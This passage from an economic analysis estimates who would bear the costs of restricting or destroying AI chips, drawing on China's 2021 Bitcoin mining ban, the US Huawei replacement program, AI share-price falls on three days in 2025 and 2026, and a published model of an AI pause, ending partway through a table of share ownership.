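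On July 3, the puzzle became 28 percent easier, the largest such change in Bitcoin's history. A miner's daily income from each trillion guesses per second rose from 23 cents to 33 cents. The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021) reported that by mid-July the puzzle was 45 percent easier than at its most difficult in May. Each machine still running therefore earned 83 percent more bitcoin.

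Nearly all of this was a transfer from Chinese owners. If the ban removed 38 percent of the world's mining power, the remaining miners gained about 340 coins a day that would otherwise have gone to the miners it shut down, worth roughly $11 million at the July price of about $33,000 a coin. Chinese owners lost the same amount and also had to pay for moving and for abandoned buildings.

Several North American companies spent heavily to expand. Hut 8 ordered 11,090 new machines and TeraWulf ordered 30,000. These orders, along with the machines returning to work, gradually ended the windfall over about six months. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that a ban in one country raises rewards elsewhere, which attracts more machines until the extra profit is gone. Companies that already had working machines in June 2021 gained the most, while those that ordered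 machines for December delivery largely missed the best period.

### US carriers had to start before the money arrived

Many small American phone and internet companies had bought equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap. The US government decided the equipment was a security risk, and a 2020 law set up a program to pay companies for removing, destroying and replacing it. Only companies with 10 million or fewer customers can apply, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program*.

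Carriers first asked for about $5.6 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the reimbursement program, accepted $4.98 billion of this as reasonable, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. That left a shortfall of $3.08 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). TechYes reports that 85 carriers had approved applications, which is consistent with the 80 that sent the FCC progress reports in early 2026.

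The FCC gave priority to carriers with 2 million or fewer customers. In July 2022, it offered them about 39.5 percent of their approved costs. The rest became available only in May 2025, after Congress had allowed the FCC to borrow it from the Treasury.

Suppose a carrier with $10 million of approved costs had done all the work as soon as it received the first offer. It would have had to fund about $6 million itself for almost three years. At 8 percent, the interest would have been about $1.4 million, which the later payment would probably not have covered. A small rural company might not have been able to borrow that much.

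Most carriers seem to have waited instead. By December 2025 they had finished only 13 of 126 projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved payments of $1.49 billion, less than Congress originally provided. So the carriers' loss while they waited was probably much smaller than $3 billion. Their main harm was having to run old networks that they knew they would have to scrap. Since 2020, the FCC had also barred them from using federal subsidies to maintain the Huawei and ZTE equipment.

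Waiting caused other problems. The FCC now covers 100 percent of the original estimates for these smaller carriers, but some report that prices have risen since they made those estimates. A carrier whose costs are 10 percent above its estimate will probably have to pay the difference. Carriers are also competing for the same equipment and workers. About 35 percent of those reporting in early 2026 had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 percent in the previous report. The carriers had finished 53 of the 126 projects by June, and the FCC gave most of the others more time.

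Level 3, a larger carrier owned by Lumen, did worse than the small carriers. The FCC first rejected its applications because the money had run out, and later offered it 29.79 percent of its approved costs. Lumen's shareholders will bear most of the remainder unless Congress provides more money.

Taxpayers paid for nearly everything else. The FCC repaid its loan in September 2026 with money from selling radio spectrum licenses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The companies that bought the licenses got value for their money, so they did not bear the cost. Taxpayers did, because the government could have spent the auction revenue on something else.

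### Who won the replacement orders

The FCC's report does not name the companies that sold the new equipment. Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung make most of the world's mobile network equipment outside China, so they probably won most of the orders for cell sites. These orders were small for them. If half of the $4.98 billion went on equipment and the rest on labor and disposal, the suppliers would share about $2.5 billion over several years. Ericsson alone sells more than $20 billion of products and services a year.

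The largest US carriers had bought little from Huawei or ZTE, so they avoided the work of replacing it. They may also have gained some customers where a small carrier's service got worse or its upgrades came late, but this is hard to measure. Huawei and ZTE had already been paid for the old equipment and lost only future sales.

### What changes if the rule is worldwide

Chinese owners who sold their machines in June 2021 received about two-thirds of the price a month earlier. Buyers in other countries paid that much because they could legally run the machines. If an international agreement required AI chips to be destroyed everywhere, no one could legally run them, and a used chip would be worth little more than scrap. Canaan's record quarter also depended on foreign customers, which Nvidia would not have under a worldwide ban on new chips.

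The US carriers could keep serving customers because other companies sold equipment that did the same job, so their loss was limited to roughly the cost of replacement and the trouble of switching. If all advanced AI chips were illegal, an AI developer whose chips were destroyed could not buy substitutes, and its customers would lose the service too.

Under a worldwide agreement, owners whose AI chips kept running could gain for longer than the remaining Bitcoin miners did in 2021. Idle Bitcoin machines soon restarted in other countries, whereas a treaty could keep idle AI chips switched off. But Bitcoin pays out the same number of coins no matter how many machines are running. AI chip owners have no such fixed payout, so they would gain only if a treaty reduced the supply of chips more than the demand for them.

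Having a powered building ready would probably be an even greater advantage with AI chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, owners of clusters just above the 16-chip limit might have to move them into large data centers, which often belong to their competitors. Those competitors could charge high rents or offer a low price for the chips. A cluster of 32 H100s cost about $1 million in mid-2025. If its owner had to sell at the discounts of June 2021, the buyer would gain about a third of the chips' remaining value.

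Small owners in China did have the advantage of being able to hide more easily. The Cambridge researchers list small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity among the main ways miners hid from the authorities, and miners who hid kept earning while the puzzle was easier. A few dozen AI chips would also be much easier to hide than a large data center. If a treaty made computing scarce, small owners who broke the law could profit from higher rents, while those who obeyed it would have to pay to move or sell cheaply.

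## Three days when AI shares fell

Investors have not yet had to price forced consolidation. The closest evidence comes from three days when AI shares fell on news suggesting that companies would buy fewer AI chips than investors had expected. On January 27, 2025, investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On September 14, 2026, they reacted to a call from the heads of the leading labs for slower AI development. On November 5, 2026, they reacted to US elections in which voters had backed limits on data centers.

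### How a price change works as a forecast

A one-day fall in a company's share price can't show how much the company would lose if a feared event happened, because the price depends on both what investors think the company could earn and how likely they think each outcome is. Suppose a treaty would destroy 60 percent of Nvidia's value, and news raises the probability of that treaty from 5 percent to 10 percent. Nvidia's shares should then fall by about 3 percent, which is 60 percent of the five-point increase. They would fall by about the same amount if a milder treaty, one that would destroy 30 percent of Nvidia's value, became ten points more likely.

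Comparing companies is more useful, because the same event becomes more likely for all of them at once. If one company's shares fall three times as far as another's on the same news, its shareholders would probably lose about three times as large a fraction of their investment if the event happened.

Shares also move for reasons unrelated to the news. The simplest correction is to subtract the percentage change in a broad index, such as the S&P 500, from that of the share price. Economists call the remainder an abnormal return. A stricter correction accounts for some shares normally swinging more than the market. If Nvidia usually moves by 1.8 percent when the S&P 500 moves by 1 percent, the index's 4.4 percent fall on November 5, 2026, would explain 7.9 points of Nvidia's 9.3 percent fall and leave 1.4 points.

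The stricter method removes too much in this case, because AI shares caused much of the market's fall. Nvidia alone makes up roughly 7 percent of the index. Simple subtraction is safer, but it still understates how badly the news hurt chipmakers and makes companies that fell less than the AI-heavy index look better than they did.

### January 27, 2025: a cheap model from China

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. On many tests, R1 matched the best model OpenAI then sold. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model underneath R1, used only about $5.6 million of computing time. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips, but it made investors ask whether American labs needed so many chips.

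Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on January 27, which cut its market value by about $589 billion, the most any company had ever lost in a day. Broadcom fell 17 percent, Micron 12 percent and AMD 6 percent. Among companies that rent out chips, Oracle fell 14 percent and Nebius more than a third. CoreWeave had not yet listed its shares. Some of the worst falls were in the power industry, where investors had been counting on demand from data centers. Vistra fell 28 percent, and Constellation Energy and the turbine maker GE Vernova each fell about 21 percent.

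The hyperscalers did much better. Meta rose 1.9 percent and Amazon 0.2 percent, while Microsoft fell 2.1 percent and Alphabet 4.2 percent. On average they lost about 1 percent, slightly less than the S&P 500's 1.5 percent. Cheaper models would reduce their costs but also help smaller rivals compete with them, and investors seem to have thought these effects roughly canceled out.

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares because they expected weaker demand for chips were badly wrong. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans for capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025, well above their 2024 spending. Nvidia's revenue rose 65 percent in its next fiscal year. People used more AI as it became cheaper, so developers needed more chips. A legal limit on training would prevent part of that increase in demand, because developers could not use the savings to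 train larger models.

Nvidia's shares regained 8.9 percent the next day but were still almost 10 percent below their level before the scare. They did not close above that level until June, after new tariffs and the export rule on the H20 chip had pushed them down again in April.

The timing of the fall is a reason to be cautious about one-day comparisons. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December and released R1 a week before the shares fell. The main news on the weekend before the fall was that DeepSeek's app had become very popular with Americans. If investors can take a month to react to public information, some of their reaction to any event will come outside the day that researchers measure.

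### September 14, 2026: the labs ask for a slowdown

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should develop its most capable models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman and other AI leaders soon agreed.

The S&P 500 lost 0.48 percent on Monday and the Nasdaq Composite 0.56 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Chip companies fell further. Nvidia closed down 3.4 percent and Micron 5.3 percent, according to CBS News's *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). AMD fell about 4 percent. Arm (chip designs), Marvell (networking chips) and Applied Materials (factory equipment) lost between 7.1 and 9.7 percent, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026).

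Hyperscalers' shares mostly rose. At mid-morning, Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta 1.4 percent, while Amazon was down 1.6 percent, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Alphabet and Meta probably gained more by the close, because they dominate the communication services sector, which ended the day up 2.8 percent. The technology sector, which includes Microsoft and Nvidia, fell 1.7 percent.

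Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation for the split. If AI keeps improving quickly, the hyperscalers have to keep building. If progress slows, they can stop and "digest what they have". Their revenue would keep growing as they filled the capacity they had already built, while their capex fell. Nvidia and CoreWeave would lose business from the hyperscalers.

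Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Amazon's free cash flow rose from minus $11.6 billion in 2022 to $36.8 billion in 2023. Lower capital spending provided only about $10 billion of that $48 billion improvement. The rest came from Amazon's operations, which earned more partly because the company used its existing warehouses better.

The comparison is imperfect because a warehouse lasts for decades, while an AI chip lasts perhaps five or six years. A hyperscaler that stopped buying chips would have a few very profitable years and then start to run short of computing power. Purchase commitments would also delay the savings. Even so, the estimates for Alphabet earlier in this report are consistent with Luria's argument unless chips earn high rents.

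Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives who is usually optimistic about technology shares, doubted that spending was at risk. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing down. Z.AI, a Chinese lab, had raised another $5 billion that weekend. Ives's argument holds for a voluntary slowdown by two companies, but it would not apply to a treaty that bound every developer in the United States and China.

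Luria also doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no lab had announced a halt to training. President Trump called the fears about AI a hoax, which made a government-imposed slowdown look unlikely. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS described the debate as a major new risk for chipmakers, but he did not expect spending to slow sharply. Nvidia's shares fell only slightly, as one would expect if investors also thought a sharp slowdown was unlikely. If a real slowdown would halve Nvidia's value, a fall of 3 percent beyond the market's implies that investors raised their estimate of its probability by only about six percentage points.

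Other news makes the day harder to interpret. Oil was above $105 a barrel, the yield on 10-year US government bonds touched 5 percent, and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Higher rates hurt companies that borrow to build, which could have widened the gap between neoclouds and hyperscalers even if views about AI hadn't changed. Amodei had also warned that AI systems might soon carry out enormous cyberattacks, and shares in three cybersecurity companies rose 12 to 14 percent.

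SoftBank's shares fell 13 percent, while ASML's fell 6 percent and TSMC's fell 1.2 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The drop in the shares of Arm, SoftBank's largest holding, could account for up to half of SoftBank's fall. Altman had also confirmed that OpenAI would not list its shares until 2027, which was bad news for SoftBank, OpenAI's most indebted large investor, whether or not AI development slowed.

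Share prices soon recovered. The Nasdaq reached a record on October 6, about 5 percent above its September 14 close, and Nvidia's market value reached a record of about $5.7 trillion around the same time.

### November 5, 2026: voters turn against data centers

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, after many of them had campaigned for restrictions on data centers. Voters in 10 states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and supported some form of restriction in all but one, according to Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. Gina Hinojosa, the new governor-elect of Texas, had promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers. Ives estimated that Texas would provide 25 to 30 percent of the industry's capacity.

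Investors first treated this as good news for the hyperscalers. On November 4, Microsoft rose 6.7 percent, Amazon 6.1 percent, Alphabet 3.2 percent and Meta 1.4 percent, while the S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026). Shares in companies that build and run data centers for others fell sharply, with Hut 8 losing 23 percent and IREN 11 percent. Nvidia lost a little over 3 percent, according to Deutscher's *Amazon, Microsoft and other tech giants close higher after Democrats’ midterm sweep* (2026).

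Investors had two reasons to bid up the hyperscalers' shares. They expected the companies to save money by building less, as Luria did in September. They also expected limits on construction to make existing data centers scarcer and more valuable, as the strategist Art Hogan said in Reuters' *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally* (2026). Apple rose nearly 7 percent in early trading. It has spent little on AI data centers but has paid much more for memory chips during the boom, so it would gain from a slowdown.

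Neoclouds could also have gained from scarcity. The technology analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that sites they already had permits for might become more valuable. But he also expected them to find it harder to finance new ones, and investors clearly thought this mattered more.

On November 5, almost all AI-related shares fell. The S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq 5.5 percent, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Nvidia fell 9.3 percent, AMD 17.3 percent, CoreWeave 9.8 percent and GE Vernova 7.5 percent. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell 2 to 4 percent, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

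The most obvious cause is the election. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, suggests that investors took a day to absorb the results. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that UBS analysts estimated construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the US data center capacity that companies had expected to add in 2028. Ives, who had dismissed the danger in September, now expected capex growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He thought builders would cancel at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States, and that up to 20 percent could face much longer delays. He still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

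Financing is another possible cause. Neoclouds depend on new loans, and interest rates had risen since late summer. On November 5 the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data center projects by three other neoclouds, Nebius, IREN and Nscale. Interest rates probably did not set off the fall in shares, since the yield on 10-year government bonds dropped that day from 4.90 to 4.84 percent. But their earlier rise may explain why companies with large debts were already so vulnerable.

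Some investors also thought that AI shares had become too expensive. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that a week earlier, Alphabet had lost 13 percent in a day after disappointing results, and Intel fell 29 percent the next day. AMD's fall is hard to explain by its own results, because the company had forecast unusually fast growth just before the fall and its shares had gained about 1 percent on November 4.

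The election was probably the main trigger, and weak finances and high share prices made the reaction worse. If investors had lost faith in AI generally, the hyperscalers should have done worse than they did, because they had spent the most on it. Over November 4 and 5 combined, Microsoft gained at least 2 percent and Amazon about 2 to 4 percent, while the S&P 500 lost 2.8 percent. Nvidia lost about 12 percent, AMD 16 percent and CoreWeave roughly 19 percent.

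A slowdown in American construction would not necessarily reduce chip sales by the same amount. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build abroad. Nvidia could sell chips for those sites, but American landowners, builders and power suppliers would lose the business. That may be why Nvidia's shares fell so much less than those of Hut 8 and IREN on the first day. Of these events, that day's fall is also the closest to a test of relocation, although the chips had not yet been installed anywhere.

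During the sell-off, the main index of chip shares touched its lowest level in more than six months, according to Reuters. The Nasdaq rose 1.1 percent on November 6, recovering less than a fifth of the previous day's fall, and remained about 11 percent below its October record. Investors were still putting money into AI two weeks after the sell-off, when they bought some $81 billion of Anthropic's shares.

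### Which companies fell most

The table shows each share's change minus the change in the S&P 500, in percentage points, at the close of trading.

| Link in the chain | January 27, 2025 | September 14, 2026 | November 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | −2.7 to +3.4 | +3.3 (the sector that Alphabet and Meta dominate) | +0.4 to +2.4 |
| Nvidia | −15.5 | −2.9 | −4.9 |
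| AMD | −4.9 | about −3.5 | −12.9 |
| Micron | −10.2 | −4.8 | no closing figure |
| Neoclouds | about −36 (Nebius) | no closing figure | −5.4 (CoreWeave) |
| GE Vernova | about −20 | no closing figure | −3.1 |

The hyperscalers did better than every supplier and neocloud in the table on all three days. Each day followed a different kind of news (a technical advance, an appeal by the labs and an election), so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, three days is a small sample, and the last two were less than eight weeks apart.

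The ranking of the other companies is much less stable. Relative to the market, Nvidia fell three times as far as AMD in January 2025, but AMD fell more than twice as far as Nvidia in November 2026. Neoclouds were probably the most sensitive overall. Nebius had the largest fall in the table, and CoreWeave lost much more than Nvidia over the two days after the election. Their heavy borrowing probably explains this.

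On the afternoon of November 5, Constellation Energy's shares were down 3 percent, about as much as the hyperscalers' and half as much as GE Vernova's. Constellation can sell electricity from its existing power plants to anyone, while GE Vernova depends on customers ordering new equipment. But in January 2025, the two companies' shares had fallen by almost the same amount, so owning existing plants does not always protect a company's share price.

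Percentages also don't show where most of the money was lost. Nvidia's 9.3 percent fall on November 5 cost its shareholders roughly $450 billion, close to half of the $1 trillion that Mollman reports for the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, the four hyperscalers in the table, Apple and Tesla). A neocloud's shareholders could lose a larger percentage of their investment and still account for only a small part of the total loss.

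The table has no row for the frontier labs, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares by November 5. SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, is an imperfect substitute. Its shares fell 8 percent in January 2025 and 13 percent in September 2026, which suggests that investors saw both events as bad for OpenAI's owners, but its stake in Arm makes it partly a chip company.

### Why the hyperscalers' advantage could disappear

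All three events threatened future spending on chips and data centers, but not the chips that companies already owned. This matters most for the hyperscalers. Their shares rose after the election because they would save money on new chips and because scarcity would make their existing data centers more valuable. If a government destroyed the chips in those data centers, only the savings would remain.

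By the earlier estimates, Alphabet's existing chips would have brought in another $114 billion to $271 billion, or about 3 to 8 percent of its market value in late October 2026. Losing that income would cancel most or all of the largest gain relative to the market that any hyperscaler made on the three days. Alphabet could lose more if its advertising business also suffered. Investors react strongly when advertising, its main source of income, looks weaker. Its shares fell 13 percent in October after growth in search advertising slowed.

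The effect on the ranking would depend on whether the law let companies buy new chips. If they could replace the ones they had lost, Nvidia's shares might rise while the hyperscalers' fell, the opposite of what happened on all three days. If the law banned new chips too, both would fall, and Nvidia would probably still fall further, because other businesses and lower capex would offset some of the hyperscalers' losses. Monitoring chips in place would most resemble the three events, since owners would keep their chips and investors would mainly be concerned with how many more they would buy.

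## A published model of an AI pause, and who holds the shares that would fall

In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, built a computer model to estimate how far share prices would fall if an international AI pause took effect. He wanted to protect his own investments and predict how strong political opposition to a pause would be.

### A two-year pause from 2028

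In McCluskey's scenario, job losses and accidents persuade governments late in 2027 that AI is a little more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts all large data centers for two years. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI progress slows to a fifth of its normal pace. Some of the idle computing power is used for inference, at lower prices. Investors expect development to resume in 2030 at about half the pace it would have had without regulation.

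The table shows his median results. The shares of the total loss are calculated from his dollar figures.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Immediate loss | Share of total loss | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1 percent | $7.5 trillion | 37.5 percent | 23.8 percent |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56.2 percent | $4.5 trillion | 22.5 percent | 49.5 percent |
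| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | 12.0 percent | $4.2 trillion | 21.0 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 68.9 percent | $2.1 trillion | 10.3 percent | 63.9 percent |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6 percent | $1.7 trillion | 8.7 percent | 34.1 percent |
| Total (S&P 500) | $72 trillion | 27.8 percent | $20.0 trillion | 100 percent | 17.6 percent |

The labs lose the largest percentage of their value but much less money than the hyperscalers, because they are worth much less to begin with. Even companies outside AI lose twice as many dollars as the labs at first, since a small percentage of their $35 trillion value is more than a large percentage of the labs' $3 trillion.

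Companies outside AI recover nearly all their losses within a year. McCluskey expects investors to overreact at first, partly because lenders will force people who bought shares with borrowed money to sell. He also expects interest rates to be about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent without one, and lower rates make ordinary companies' future profits worth more today. After a year, AI companies and their suppliers account for 98 percent of the remaining $12.7 trillion loss.

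### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

The next table shows how the immediate falls change when McCluskey varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range tested | Fall in the S&P 500 | Fall in hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | low to high | 22.5 to 31.8 percent | 26.8 to 40.4 percent |
| Dependence of AI's near-term value on new training runs | low to high | 22.2 to 31.2 percent | 26.3 to 38.9 percent |
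| Growth in computing capacity if demand were unlimited | 40 to 80 percent a year | 24.1 to 30.8 percent | 29.0 to 38.4 percent |
| Pace of progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75 to 30 percent | 24.5 to 30.3 percent | 29.5 to 37.7 percent |
| Length of the pause | one to four years | 27.5 to 29.6 percent | 33.7 to 36.7 percent |

If AI is less important to growth and most of its value comes from existing models, the S&P 500 falls by 18.9 percent. If both assumptions are reversed, it falls by 35.9 percent.

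Quadrupling the length of the pause adds only about two percentage points to the fall, because most of the loss comes later. In McCluskey's forecast, AI revenue in 2028 is $911 billion with a pause, 2 percent less than the year before, and it starts growing again in 2029. But by 2040 it reaches only $26 trillion, compared with $201 trillion without a pause. The two years of the pause account for $1.8 trillion of the $543 trillion in revenue lost through 2040. Investors would therefore care much more about the rules after 2030 than about the pause.

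Shares would fall much less if a government could convince investors that development would return to full speed after the pause than if it left the later rules undecided. But a government that paused AI because it thought AI was dangerous would find it hard to make that promise credible.

### Testing the assumptions

McCluskey assumes that without a pause, economic growth would gradually rise to 30 percent a year by 2040. This is mainly his guess about what investors will believe in 2028, once they have seen how powerful AI has become. If growth rose evenly from 3 percent in 2027, the economy would be about eight times as large by 2040.

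In late 2026, investors did not seem to expect growth that fast. Such growth should push interest rates far higher, as his own 11 percent forecast suggests, but the 10-year US government bond yielded less than 5 percent in early November. A pause announced now would therefore remove less expected growth. Interest rates would also fall less, so companies outside AI might not recover as quickly.

The model's sector values are for the end of 2027, but the labs had already reached its figure for them by early December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $3 trillion. If the labs doubled in value before a pause, a 68.9 percent fall would cost their owners more than $4 trillion.

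The chip figure is probably close too, since Nvidia alone was worth about $4.4 trillion after its fall on November 5. The hyperscalers are still worth less than McCluskey's figure of $22 trillion. Even if all five were worth as much as Alphabet was in late October, their total would be $18 trillion. He also counts some wealth twice, because hyperscalers and chipmakers own part of the labs. If they own a quarter, about $0.5 trillion of the $20 trillion loss appears in two rows of his table.

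His "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.5 trillion is clearly wrong, because investors can't lose more than their shares are worth, and this is about 12 times the value of all the shares in his model. It is also more than four times the total wealth of American households, which was $195.9 trillion in mid-2026, as Megaw reported in *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (2026).

The mistake probably comes from misapplying a valuation ratio. McCluskey puts the present value of all the lost revenue at $111.9 trillion, and $839.5 trillion is almost exactly 7.5 times that. Investors sometimes value a company at a multiple of one year's revenue, as a shortcut for adding up its future profits. But the $111.9 trillion is already the total for many years of revenue, so multiplying it counts the same years several times.

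The $20 trillion loss does not have this problem. The AI sectors account for $15.8 trillion of it, which is 14 percent of the present value of their lost revenue, a believable profit margin. The sector losses are still guesses, but they are at least consistent with his revenue forecast.

McCluskey's result for the hyperscalers is more doubtful. Their shares fall further than the market in his model, but they did better than the market on all three days when AI shares fell on fears of lower spending. Investors on those days seem to have valued the money that hyperscalers would save on new chips, a saving he does not discuss. A real pause would threaten much more of their future income than those events did, so their shares could do worse than on those days but better than in his model.

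### A pause compared with destroying the chips

In McCluskey's model, owners keep their chips and can use most of them for other purposes. The pause it describes therefore resembles monitoring chips in place, and the model includes no cost for moving or destroying them.

The value of existing chips is small compared with the losses McCluskey models. A 34.1 percent fall in Alphabet's share price would cost its shareholders about $1.2 trillion. By the earlier estimate, the chips Alphabet owns at the end of 2026 would earn another $114 billion to $271 billion, so losing them would add at most about a fifth to that loss. But if a law prevented Alphabet from replacing them, the company would also lose the AI income it would keep under McCluskey's pause.

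Two commenters on the announcement of Plan A debated how much worse destruction would be. One guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a crash 30 to 50 percent as large as the one that would follow an announcement that governments would dismantle the whole AI chip supply chain. Plan A begins with a complete halt, and investors could not be sure that the halt would end. They would also dislike putting data centers in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese bombs.

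The other commenter thought this was too high, because investors would also see a good chance that the halt would end soon, and because Plan A allows a lot of growth during the ten years before superintelligence. If investors saw a 30 percent chance that Plan A would end in destruction, the crash should be at least 30 percent as large. This commenter thought the real chance might be half that.

They also disagreed about how much value a delay destroys. Suppose Plan A delays a set of profits by ten years and dismantling delays them by 100 years. If investors discount future profits by 2 percent a year, the shorter delay destroys 18 percent of their value and the longer one 86 percent, so Plan A's loss is about a fifth as large. If they discount by 7 percent, the losses are 49 percent and nearly 100 percent, so Plan A's is about half as large. For a plain ten-year delay, the first commenter's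 range looks reasonable, because investors demand higher returns on shares than the low interest rates on safe investments that the second commenter cited.

McCluskey's figures point to the top of that range or above it. If dismantling made every AI company in his model worthless and companies outside AI fell by 12 percent, the total loss would be $41 trillion, or 57 percent of the market. His pause causes about half that fall. But the hyperscalers would keep some value because they have other businesses, so a pause like his would probably be more than half as bad as dismantling. Plan A could still be milder than his pause, since it would let computing capacity grow about a hundredfold by 2033.

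However, dismantling chip factories could also badly hurt companies outside AI that need chips. If those companies' shares fell by 30 percent, the market would lose 66 percent of its value in total, and the loss from McCluskey's pause would be only about 42 percent as large.

### How much of a chipmaker's price depends on growth

A discounted cash flow calculation shows why chipmakers fall so far in a pause that leaves existing chips running. It adds up the cash a company should produce in future, after reducing each year's amount because investors have to wait for it and might never receive it. Wang and Chen give the standard formula in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which for a five-year forecast is:

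V = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + … + C₅/(1+r)⁵ + T/(1+r)⁵

V is the company's value today, C₁ to C₅ are its free cash flows in each of the next five years, and r is the yearly return that investors demand. T is the value, at the end of the fifth year, of all later free cash flows.

Suppose a chipmaker produces $1 billion of free cash flow this year and investors demand a 10 percent return. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI capital spending will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031, or 16 percent a year. If the chipmaker's cash flow grows at that rate, it reaches $2.1 billion in five years, and the next five years of cash flow are worth $5.9 billion today. If cash flow then grows by 3 percent a year forever, all later cash flow is worth another $19.2 billion today.

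The whole company is worth $25.1 billion, and more than three-quarters of that depends on cash arriving after 2031. The table shows what happens if the law changes the company's future sales.

| Cash flow | Value today | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 16 percent a year for five years, then by 3 percent | $25.1 billion | |
| Stops for two years, then follows the same path | $20.7 billion | 17 percent |
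| Stops for two years, then grows by 8 percent a year for five years and by 3 percent after that | $15.0 billion | 40 percent |
| Stays at $1 billion a year forever | $10.0 billion | 60 percent |
| Falls to $0.1 billion a year forever | $1.0 billion | 96 percent |

Growth accounts for 60 percent of the price, or 57 percent if investors demand a 12 percent return. A two-year delay lowers the price much less than permanently slower growth does, as in McCluskey's model. His 56 percent fall for semiconductor companies lies between the third and fourth rows. The last row is the earlier example, in which a treaty holds the world's computing capacity flat and chipmakers sell only replacements.

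Investors may already expect less from Nvidia than the first row assumes. Its profit in the October quarter was $65.3 billion, or $261 billion a year, so at $4.4 trillion the company was worth about 17 times its yearly profit. If investors require a 10 percent return, a company whose profit never grew would be worth 10 times its yearly profit. On that basis, expected growth accounts for about 40 percent of Nvidia's price. The other 60 percent depends on customers spending as much on chips every year as they do now.

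They might stop even without a treaty. Wang and Chen warn that customers may order more chips than they need during a shortage and cancel when supply catches up, and that competition could reduce chipmakers' margins. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites two estimates of the yearly revenue that AI companies need to justify their investment: $650 billion from J.P. Morgan and $2 trillion from Bain. McCluskey assumes that shares are not in a bubble before the pause. If they are, part of the loss would happen later even without a treaty.

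### Who owns the shares

Most American shares belong to households, directly or through funds. Official figures can count the same share twice. If a household owns an exchange-traded fund that owns Nvidia, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* list both the household's stake in the fund and the fund's Nvidia shares. The accounts put all publicly traded US equity at $93.6 trillion in June 2026, or about $78 trillion without exchange-traded and closed-end funds.

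Foreigners own roughly a quarter of the stock of listed US companies. The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026) gives their share of all US equities in June 2025 as 18 percent, but that total includes investment funds and private companies. Foreigners held $15.2 trillion of common stock, which was 24 percent of the roughly $63 trillion that listed companies, excluding funds, were worth at the time.

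Households hold about four-fifths of Americans' shares outside pension plans. In September 2025 the richest 1 percent held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, and the next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion. In early 2026 the next 40 percent held 11.6 percent of the total and the poorer half of the population held 1.1 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. These figures imply that the richest 1 percent hold half of these shares and funds and the next 9 percent hold 37 percent.

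The next table divides McCluskey's $20 trillion immediate loss in these proportions. It assumes that every group owns the same mix of companies.

| Who bears the loss | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent of US households | $6.0 trillion | 30 percent |
| Next 9 percent | $4.5 trillion | 22 percent |
| Next 40 percent | $1.4 trillion | 7 percent |
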